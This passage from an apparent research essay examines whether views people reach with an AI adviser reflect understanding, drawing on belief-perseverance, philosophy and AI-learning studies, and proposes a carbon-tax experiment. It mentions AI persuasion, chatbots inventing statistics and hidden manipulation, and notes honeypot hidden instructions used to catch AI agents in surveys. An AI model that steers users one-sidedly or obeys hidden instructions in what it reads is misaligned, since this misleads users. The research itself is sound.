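| Not told the files were fictitious, wrote no explanation | 80.6 |
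| Told, after writing an explanation | 67.6 |
| Told, wrote no explanation | 36.0 |

Each average comes from ten students, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but writing an explanation significantly increased perseverance on this measure and on all the measures combined. Anderson and colleagues think that once someone has made up a causal story, it keeps making the conclusion seem likely even without the evidence. Students in one group described a firefighter braving the flames while a timid colleague stood by, and students in the other described a man who weighed the dangers and didn't rush in. Both stories are believable, yet one student told the researchers that the opposite version of the study would fail because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

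Commitment could in principle explain these results, since the students had marked on a scale what pattern they saw before learning that the files were fictitious. Anderson and colleagues reply that the scale covered only the two files, not firefighters in general, and that the same perseverance had appeared in an earlier study without the scale. They also point out that keeping the belief can be reasonable, because a fictitious file might lead someone to think of a real mechanism or remember a real firefighter.

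The students gave their answers in the same session, so the experiment did not measure effects over months. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, used a delay of about a week. They showed students a video of a theft, then asked questions containing false details, such as a grey jacket described as red. Some students still endorsed the false details a week after a standard explanation of the deception. In a second study, an explanation that named and described each false detail removed the effect.

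Belief perseverance complicates the argument's first premise. Explaining a conclusion to oneself does seem to make it last, but this also happened when students explained a pattern that the researchers had made up. A lasting conclusion may therefore show that a person has an explanation for it and doesn't merely accept it, but not that the explanation is correct or that the person would notice if it were wrong.

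### Why people lose conclusions they did understand

Suppose the man with the carbon tax fully understood the case for it. Richer households burn more fuel and pay more of the tax, so an equal rebate to everyone leaves most poor households better off. Two months later he has forgotten the figures. He feels less sure and answers 50, though he could work out the argument again in a minute if asked.

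He might also have learned something. If the government drops the rebate, the argument that persuaded him no longer applies, and he should lower his rating. A person who had only accepted that carbon taxes are good might read the same news and not see that it matters. In that situation understanding makes a conclusion less likely to last. Say that 30% of those who understood still support the tax after the announcement, compared with 50% of those who only accepted it. Starting again from 50%, a person whose support has faded now has a 58% chance of having understood:

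$$P(\text{understood} \mid \text{faded}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.58$$

Social pressure can also pull people back to their old opinions. If his brother-in-law runs a haulage firm and the family eats together every Sunday, supporting a fuel tax is harder for him than it was in a private chat with a machine. Fishkin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why participants returned to their old opinions after they left Dallas and went back to their usual friends and news sources.

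Old habits of thought can bring back an earlier view without any outside pressure. The man may have spent thirty years thinking of a tax as money that the government takes and wastes. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot gave him a good argument against applying that thought here, but didn't erase the habit. When the survey company calls during dinner, the old thought comes to mind first and he answers 45. He might well return to 60 if he went over the reasons again, so this kind of fading should show up more in re-rating than in reconsideration.

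### When the reasons are gone but the conclusion remains

Philosophers use the term "the problem of forgotten evidence" for cases in which someone keeps a belief but forgets the grounds for it. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) observes that we no longer remember what we first based most of our beliefs on.

In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman preferred a rule that lets people keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad. According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman was rejecting a theory that requires people to keep track of their justifications and give up any belief that has lost them. He argued that people can't remember most of their justifications and shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they don't need. The theory would therefore have them abandon most of what they believe, which he considered absurd.

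Feldman replies that there is an option in between, because a person who has lost one justification often acquires another. He had forgotten how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he argues that he was still justified in believing it, because he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He contrasts this with believing that it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic without a forecast or any reason to think oneself good at guessing. That belief is unjustified even if nothing counts against it.

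David Christensen compares two beliefs in an example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*. A man believes that India has more people than the United States but can't say where he learned it. He also decides, without looking, that a coin has landed tails. He can't cite grounds for either belief, but Christensen considers only the first reasonable, because the man can assume that he got it from a reliable source and that someone would have corrected him by now if it were false. Hamid Vahid objects that the man has forgotten only who told him about India and still remembers that he had good evidence. Vahid also thinks that someone who forgets their evidence may still have a justification and lose only the ability to show it.

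Alvin Goldman similarly held that a belief formed on good evidence can remain justified even if its owner can no longer defend it. His best-known version of the problem compares two people who hold the same belief and have forgotten its source, one of whom originally had good evidence and the other bad. For example, two men might both answer 60 on the carbon tax without being able to say why, one because of an accurate account of how rebates work and the other because of statistics that a chatbot invented. If the past matters, only the first man's belief is justified, even though asking the men for their reasons now wouldn't reveal any difference. Philosophers who think that only a person's present state of mind matters have to treat the two alike or find some present difference between them.

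On Feldman's view, a person who has forgotten an AI adviser's reasons needs some other ground for confidence in the conclusion. He might know that the adviser has a good record on such questions, or that he himself tends to judge arguments well when he takes his time. He also has some support if nobody has contradicted him on a subject that comes up in conversation and in the news, such as the population of India, but much less if nobody around him discusses the subject.

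All of this concerns whether the man's belief is justified, which is separate from whether he understands it. Someone who can't recall any of the reasons doesn't understand the conclusion now, even if he understood it perfectly during the conversation. The argument from lasting to understanding doesn't clearly distinguish past from present understanding. Its third step says that the person "understood". A later rating might support that a little, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the person still understands.

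Memory experiments suggest that people can keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. In the experiment by Lodge and others, people's evaluations of invented candidates reflected positions they could no longer recall. Similarly, Sheen's participants who remembered the chatbot's argument accurately had changed their minds no more than those who didn't. Someone who weighs each argument carefully, updates their opinion as they go and then forgets the arguments will give the same answer in a follow-up as someone who never weighed any.

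Forgetting doesn't fully explain belief perseverance, which the encyclopedia attributes to people failing to recall that the discredited evidence had convinced them. Anderson's students had heard about the fictitious files minutes earlier and could accurately describe what they had heard, but they thought it had little to do with what they now believed about firefighters.

### What moral understanding requires

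Philosophers have argued most about accepting a conclusion on someone's word when it is a moral one. Alison Hills's survey of the debate, *Moral Testimony* (2013), starts with a person who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. It seems fine for that person to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer, but many people find it odd to ask the friend whether eating them is wrong and believe that answer without any reasons. Hills calls the second answer pure moral testimony. A person who trusts it forms and keeps a judgment solely on the basis of someone else's.

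Her explanation of the oddness is that such a person may gain moral knowledge but not moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person has to believe that it is wrong, believe the right reason for it, and have six abilities. Suppose the conclusion is that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, and the reason is that it supports farming that causes too much suffering. The person can then:

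1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. start from the facts about suffering and conclude that it is wrong;
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as buying fur, from the facts about that case;
5. start from the conclusion and supply the right reason;
6. do the same for the similar case.

People acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so nobody can pass them on in a sentence. Hills also holds that a person can understand why something is true only if it is true. The two sets of students in the firefighter experiment reached opposite conclusions, so at least one set was wrong and, on Hills's account, lacked this understanding, however fluently the students explained their conclusion.

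A conversation with an AI adviser is rarely pure moral testimony, because the adviser usually gives reasons. The user needs only the first ability to follow the conversation. Whether they also gain the other five depends on what they do with the reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* presents a more hopeful view of conversation, arguing that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential.

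Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks the abilities Hills lists are too narrow, partly because they leave out what people learn from living through something. Someone who has been bullied may recognise bullying at once and still explain it badly. If Sliwa is right and we judge people's understanding by the reasons they give, we will underrate some of those who understand best.

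Hills thinks understanding matters because it lets people judge new cases correctly and do the right thing for the right reason. Kant's shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest does the right thing but deserves no moral credit. According to Hills, even a well-meaning shopkeeper falls short if he gives correct change only because somebody said it was right, since the reasons that make it right played no part in his choice.

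### In defence of taking someone's word

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs raises no special problem. People do it all the time when they ask for advice. In one example, Susan can't decide whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. She knows she is inclined to excuse her friends and might overcorrect if she tried to allow for it, so the best she can do is ask someone who isn't involved. In other cases the adviser is better at telling such things apart, as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray than a student does.

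Sliwa thinks the cases that make relying on moral testimony look bad are troubling for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, phoning is a good idea. In other cases, people ask for advice only so that they can blame the adviser later.

She also doubts that reconsidering always improves a judgment. If Susan keeps deliberating after her friend has told her that it is bullying, the bias that made her ask may help her explain the answer away. This makes it harder to detect steering by having people reconsider alone. Suppose an adviser persuades a man that he owes his sister half of an inheritance, and a month later, after careful reflection, he decides that he doesn't. We can't tell from his change of mind whether the adviser steered him or he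 talked himself out of good advice.

Sliwa's defence has a limit that matters for AI advisers. In an example she takes from Hills, Eleanor stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and believes a trustworthy friend who says it is. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor has gone wrong, because the question is so controversial that an equally trustworthy friend could have told her the opposite, and she has no way to tell which friend is right. The problem isn't limited to morality, since the owner of a disputed Monet also faces it when experts disagree. In some of the persuasion experiments, researchers decided at random whether a participant's chatbot would support Harris or Trump, or argue for or against a conspiracy theory, so chance determined what a participant who believed it on trust came to believe.

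David Enoch's *Moral Deference* goes further than Sliwa and argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty because, other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. In an invented example, a person's own judgment would be right 70% of the time and an expert's 90%, so a person who doesn't defer triples that risk, and other people may be harmed. Enoch admits that deference still seems fishy, and suggests that this is because the emotions that go with moral judgment respond to particular features of an act, such as its cruelty, and not to the bare fact that it is wrong. Someone who knows only that an expert condemns the act doesn't know of any such feature to respond to.

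The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills called it "unacceptable" for adults to refuse to think about moral questions themselves. In her later survey, she says that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares it to abstaining from wine. A temperate person would stop after one glass, but someone who can't does better not to start. Likewise, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find a reliable person and do what that person says. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony never gives a person understanding, ignoring it doesn't either.

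### Whether acceptance is a defect

Whether acceptance is good enough depends on what the person needs the conclusion for. Hills retells an example by the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it. When the women he knows call a man sexist, he often can't see why, and Jones thinks he should believe them anyway, which seems right. But believing them won't make Peter better at judging the next man, and if the women move away he will have to rely on his own poor judgment.

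A user who has accepted an AI adviser's conclusion is in much the same position after withdrawal. His answer may be good enough to vote on, if the adviser was reliable and he had reason to think so. But he can't adapt it when the government changes the rebate, or say what is wrong with a clever objection. He also can't check whether the adviser steered him, because that requires working through the reasons, which he doesn't have. This may be tolerable for a carbon tax, since other people are arguing about it in public. It would be much more serious if most of a society had reached its view of the long-term future this way.

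Re-rating shows whether a person's conclusion lasted, which determines their row in the table below but not their column. The columns describe what people can do now, so the top right cell holds people with very different histories, including some who once understood the reasons but have since forgotten them.

| | Can give the reasons | Cannot give the reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion lasted | A nurse still supports the carbon tax. She explains that richer households pay more of it, so an equal rebate leaves most poor households better off. | A driver still answers 60. He remembers deciding that the tax was fair, but can't say what the rebate is for. |
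| Conclusion faded | A teacher can still explain the case for the tax. She turned against it when the government dropped the rebate. | A student is back at 40. He remembers only that the chatbot seemed to know a lot. |

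## Testing people without the AI

To find out whether people understand a conclusion, researchers have to have them use it. Education researchers do this for school subjects by letting some students work with an AI and others without it, then taking the AI away and giving everyone the same test.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, then students practised on a set of problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

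The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, or with a chatbot as well. The chatbot was either GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The scores below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each chatbot is the average for students without one plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

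| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than students who had only books and notes. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

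When the researchers tested GPT Base on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods. But exam scores were not clearly lower on the problems where its logic most often failed. Bastani and colleagues think students did worse mainly because they used it as a "crutch", getting answers without working through the problems. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Asking people whether they understood an adviser's reasons is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

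Adults can show a similar drop within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave Americans fraction problems or reading comprehension questions, and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. "Persistence" in the title means not giving up, rather than how long beliefs last. The researchers measured it by how often people skipped a problem.

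| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.08, 0.01 |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the chatbot. The second experiment tested everyone without AI beforehand, and the gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first.

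The reading questions are the closest of these tasks to following an argument. The share solved was 13 percentage points lower among people who had used AI, and extra skipping could account for up to 7 of those points. Some of the drop may therefore be because people were less willing to try, especially as nobody's pay depended on correct answers. The control group had also worked through the earlier questions alone, so the AI group may have missed useful practice rather than lost any skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the drop would last even a few hours.

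People's results seemed to depend on how they used the chatbot. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference could reflect motivation, although the groups had done about equally well at the start.

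### When AI help raises later scores

AI help can also improve how well people later do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They chose at random who could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without it. About a week later, the students took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

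Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the control group averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Graders who didn't know which group a student had been in also gave the AI group's unaided essays slightly higher marks, again with some uncertainty. The AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for 17% to 22% of its lead on that test. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

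The results from Turkey and Middlebury may be opposite because the Turkish students were practising a skill their teacher had just shown them, and GPT Base let them skip the practice. The Middlebury students were learning unfamiliar material, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. Those who only had it do the work for them scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group on their first essays and slightly below it on their unaided essays a week later. But they made up 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

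Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly assigned some people to conditions encouraging them to learn from an AI, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. This raised later test scores in four of the experiments. In other research, AI has made little difference to unaided results. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning mathematical proof with AI access scored 2.56 points higher on homework than those without it, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly in an exam without AI (69.95 against 71.52).

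Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports a larger trial of AI tutoring, in which Google's Gemini raised secondary students' mathematics scores by 0.258 standard deviations over eight weeks. The trial is harder to use here because Ghahramani doesn't say whether the students took the tests without Gemini.

People who answer equally well can also differ in how well they explain a subject. For *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants learned about a topic such as planting a vegetable garden, either from an AI summary or through a web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. According to *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), those who used AI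 felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know how the writers had learned found that advice less helpful.

One experiment gave 1,979 people the same information as either a set of linked websites or a ChatGPT-style summary, and the difference in depth remained. People may therefore learn something from putting the material together that they don't learn from reading a finished summary. But Melumad and Yun judged depth from people's own reports and the advice they wrote, not from a knowledge test. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Short, dull advice may reflect either a lack of knowledge or a wish to finish quickly.

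### Questions without an answer key

All these tests concern subjects where a grader can check the facts or the answer. But if a chatbot persuades someone that people should be free to sell a kidney, and that person changes their mind two months later, a grader can't mark either answer wrong.

Graders can still check whether a person's reasons support the conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) wrote replies to everyday dilemmas in which the same decision could rest on different values. For example, an adviser might tell a parent to turn down a promotion because children need time with their parents, or because saying no now leaves room for a better offer later. The researchers asked people to identify the decision and the value behind each reply, and kept a reply only if people who rejected the value recognised it about as accurately as people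 who shared it. Researchers studying moral conclusions could train and check their graders in the same way.

This solves only part of the problem. Two careful graders may agree that a person has argued consistently from bodily freedom to support for kidney sales, but disagree about whether bodily freedom matters more than the risk of exploiting the poor. Such a study can measure whether people can use the reasons for their conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is true. On Hills's account, understanding requires both. It would therefore make sense to begin with a question that is partly factual.

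### A study of conclusions reached with an adviser

The carbon tax would do. Everyone first rates their support for it from 0 to 100. The researchers then assign people at random to one of four groups:

- People in the dialogue group spend 15 minutes with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the tax, using only true claims.
- People in the text group read an article containing the arguments that the chatbot gave to one member of the dialogue group.
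- People in the discussion group talk about the tax with about nine others, without AI or briefing materials.
- People in the control group chat with the AI about an unrelated subject.

Everyone rates the tax again afterwards. Comparing the dialogue and text groups shows how much conversation adds beyond the arguments themselves. Part of that difference may come from tailoring, because people who read an article get answers to someone else's doubts. The discussion group shows how much people can work out among themselves. Some of them may come to favour the tax more and others less, and these changes could cancel out in the average rating, so their performance on the later tasks will be more informative.

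Two months later, everyone comes back and answers without AI. They re-rate the tax first, because the five tasks that follow will make them think about it.

Participants first write the best case they can for the tax, whatever their own view. The control group does this too, because some people could have explained the tax before the study. Testing only the people the adviser persuaded would bias the comparison, since a chatbot and an article may persuade different kinds of people.

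Next, participants answer an objection that their conversation or article did not cover, such as the claim that factories will move to countries without a carbon tax. The researchers can check each person's transcript and then choose an objection from a prepared list. The other two groups get objections from the same list.

Participants then apply the reasoning to a new case. A city charges drivers to enter the centre and shares the money equally among all residents. In one version, most of the drivers are well-paid office workers, and in another, most are night cleaners with no bus home. The argument that an equal rebate helps poorer people holds only in the first version. Someone who has learned only that rebates make charges fair will approve of both. Graders should score verdicts separately from explanations because, as Sliwa points out, people may recognise a wrong even when they explain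 it badly.

After that, they read several arguments for the tax and mark any that are unsound. One is deliberately bad, such as "Sweden taxes carbon and Sweden is rich, so a carbon tax would make us rich." People may accept it just because they like the conclusion. Some people will reject everything, so the score should be the percentage of bad arguments rejected minus the percentage of good ones rejected. A group that rejects 80% of the bad arguments and 50% of the good ones scores 30 points, less than the 50 points for a group that rejects 60% and 10%.

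Finally, the researchers truthfully tell people in the dialogue and text groups that the chatbot had instructions to argue for the tax and not to raise the best objections. They then ask people to reconsider the question and give a new rating. A random half of each group should reconsider before hearing about the instructions, because some people will change their minds just from thinking again.

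| Task | What success would suggest | What failure would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the reasons | The person can explain the conclusion, or has memorised the chatbot's wording | They forgot the reasons, never took them in, or explain themselves badly |
| Answer a new objection | They can use the reasons and not just repeat them | They may know only the arguments they heard |
| Judge a new case | They see which facts the argument depends on | They have learned a slogan |
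| Find the bad argument | They judge arguments by quality | They accept whatever supports their side |
| Reconsider after learning of the bias | A steady rating suggests reasons of their own, or commitment | A fall suggests trust in the adviser, or sensible caution |

The rating after the disclosure means little without the other tasks. Suppose the man in the carbon tax example stays at 60. If he also answered the objection and judged both cities correctly, his view probably no longer depends on the chatbot. If he failed those tasks, he may be sticking to a position for its own sake, or relying on an explanation he came up with himself, like the ones Anderson's students wrote about firefighters. If he passed them and still drops to 50, he may reasonably suspect that the chatbot left out something he hasn't thought of.

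If the dialogue group gives higher follow-up ratings than the text group but does no better on the tasks, the conversation has persuaded people more without measurably improving their understanding. If the two groups give the same ratings but the dialogue group does better on the tasks, the conversation has improved understanding in a way that the ratings alone would miss. If the discussion group does best, people may gain more from finding reasons themselves. There was a hint of this in the small follow-up in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*.

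### What researchers have tried already

No published study seems to combine these measures, but several have used a measure similar to one of them. *Just the facts* asked 584 people what had persuaded them to believe less in a conspiracy theory. Most cited facts, evidence or logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. This is evidence that they weren't purely deferring to the AI, but they answered straight after the conversation, when they could still remember what the chatbot had told them.

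*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether people can detect bad arguments. Participants discussed questions in science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for a set answer. When they never learned the right answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them in 48% of cases and one that was always right in 38%, which was not a significant difference. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. People can evidently learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they struggle to tell from its arguments that it is bad. On questions such as kidney sales, nobody can show them the correct answer afterwards.

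Researchers have also revealed an AI's bias and then asked people to judge again. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose whether to keep a book or take cash, then chose again after learning which books the AI had been promoting for sponsors. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated an AI's advice as less accurate, and intended to rely on it less, after the researchers told them how it had tried to manipulate them. Those ratings measure trust in the adviser, while the carbon tax study would also measure whether people's conclusions change.

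The carbon tax study has to wait until the end to disclose that the chatbot was meant to persuade participants, because an earlier warning would change the conversation. In an experiment with 1,500 people in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), this disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. Of the people who received it, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.1% of those who did not. Only 79.1% could correctly recall the disclosure afterwards, so the carbon tax study should check that people have read and understood it.

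The nearest existing study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), found that AI dialogues reduced false beliefs but built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. Re-rating alone would miss this kind of difference. However, judging new claims is a broader skill than being able to use the reasons for one conclusion, so a person could understand exactly why one rumour is false and still believe the next.

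### How many people it would need

The effect on ratings will probably be small by the time of the follow-up. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, so the study should be able to detect a difference of about 2 points between two groups. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs:

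$$n = \frac{2(1.960 + 0.842)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2(2.802)^2 \times 20^2}{2^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. The figure 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

Each group needs 1,570 people to complete the follow-up. If 60% return, the researchers must start with 1,570 ÷ 0.6, or about 2,617 people per group and 10,468 across all four. They may need to recruit more, because some people pay too little attention for their answers to be useful. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* removed 27% of completed first sessions after quality checks. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 3,585 people per group.

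The discussion condition needs more people because members of the same group influence one another. If differences between groups of ten account for 5% of the variation in ratings, the number needed at the follow-up rises by a factor of 1.45 (1 + 9 × 0.05), to about 2,280.

Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the number of participants needed. If first and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes 49% of the variance in the later ratings, and about 800 people per group are enough. It is safer to plan for the original, larger sample until a pilot study measures that correlation after two months.

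Even 1,570 people would be too few to compare the ratings of the dialogue and text groups. In the 2025 political experiments, conversations were initially 41% more persuasive than a written message. If the conversation's effect fell to 1.9 points and the same ratio held, the text's effect would be about 1.3 points. Detecting that difference of roughly 0.55 points would take more than 20,000 people per group.

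The tasks should need fewer people than ratings, because AI help can have larger effects on what people can do. A 2-point difference in ratings, with a standard deviation of 20, is only 0.1 standard deviations. The reading experiment found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which 90 people per group would be enough to detect. The test gain at Middlebury was 0.21 standard deviations after a week, which would take about 360 people per group. Nobody knows whether a dialogue and an article would differ by that much, but the tasks are a more practical way to compare them than ratings. Graders could mark the written answers of a few hundred randomly chosen people in each group, while everyone else only re-rates the tax.

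### Keeping other chatbots out of the test

A participant who pastes the objection into a chatbot will probably answer it very well, so a person with no understanding would look like the best in the study. To guard against this, the Middlebury experiment brought students into a room where two supervisors watched each session. Students put their phones away, and the software regularly recorded what they had written so that large blocks of text appearing at once would stand out.

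That would be expensive to do with thousands of people around the country. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tests cheaper ways to detect AI use in online surveys. One sign is that a person copies text from the survey and pastes in text from elsewhere. Another is that they paste something into every open question. These signs can wrongly flag honest people, such as those who draft their answers in a word processor. They also miss anyone who uses a browser extension or retypes an AI's answer from their phone.

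Some apparent participants may be automated agents. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends honeypot questions, which contain text that people can't see but an AI may respond to, such as an instruction to mention a favourite ice cream flavour. These questions can catch an agent filling in the survey, but not a person who reads the question and asks a chatbot about it in their own words.

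Software that detects AI writing is also not enough by itself. At Middlebury, a detector flagged 6.6% of the text in the control group's first essays as AI-generated, even though these students were not allowed to use AI. Some may have cheated, and others may write in a style similar to AI's.

A better check would be to have a few hundred randomly chosen people do the tasks aloud on a video call, where an interviewer asks them to explain an answer or consider a slightly different case. If people working unsupervised write much better answers than these people give, outside help is a likely reason. The interview might make some people nervous or help them think, so it should include people from all four groups, and the researchers should also compare the groups using only the interview results.

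People may also have asked a chatbot about carbon taxes during the two months before the test. After the re-rating, the researchers should ask whether they did and invite them to share the relevant chats. At Middlebury, only 5% of students had looked up more about their topic in the week between sessions, but two months is longer and carbon taxes are in the news. Excluding everyone who had used AI would create a new problem, because a good conversation with the adviser might have made them curious enough to ask another chatbot. The main analysis should include these people, and a second analysis should show how much the results change without them.
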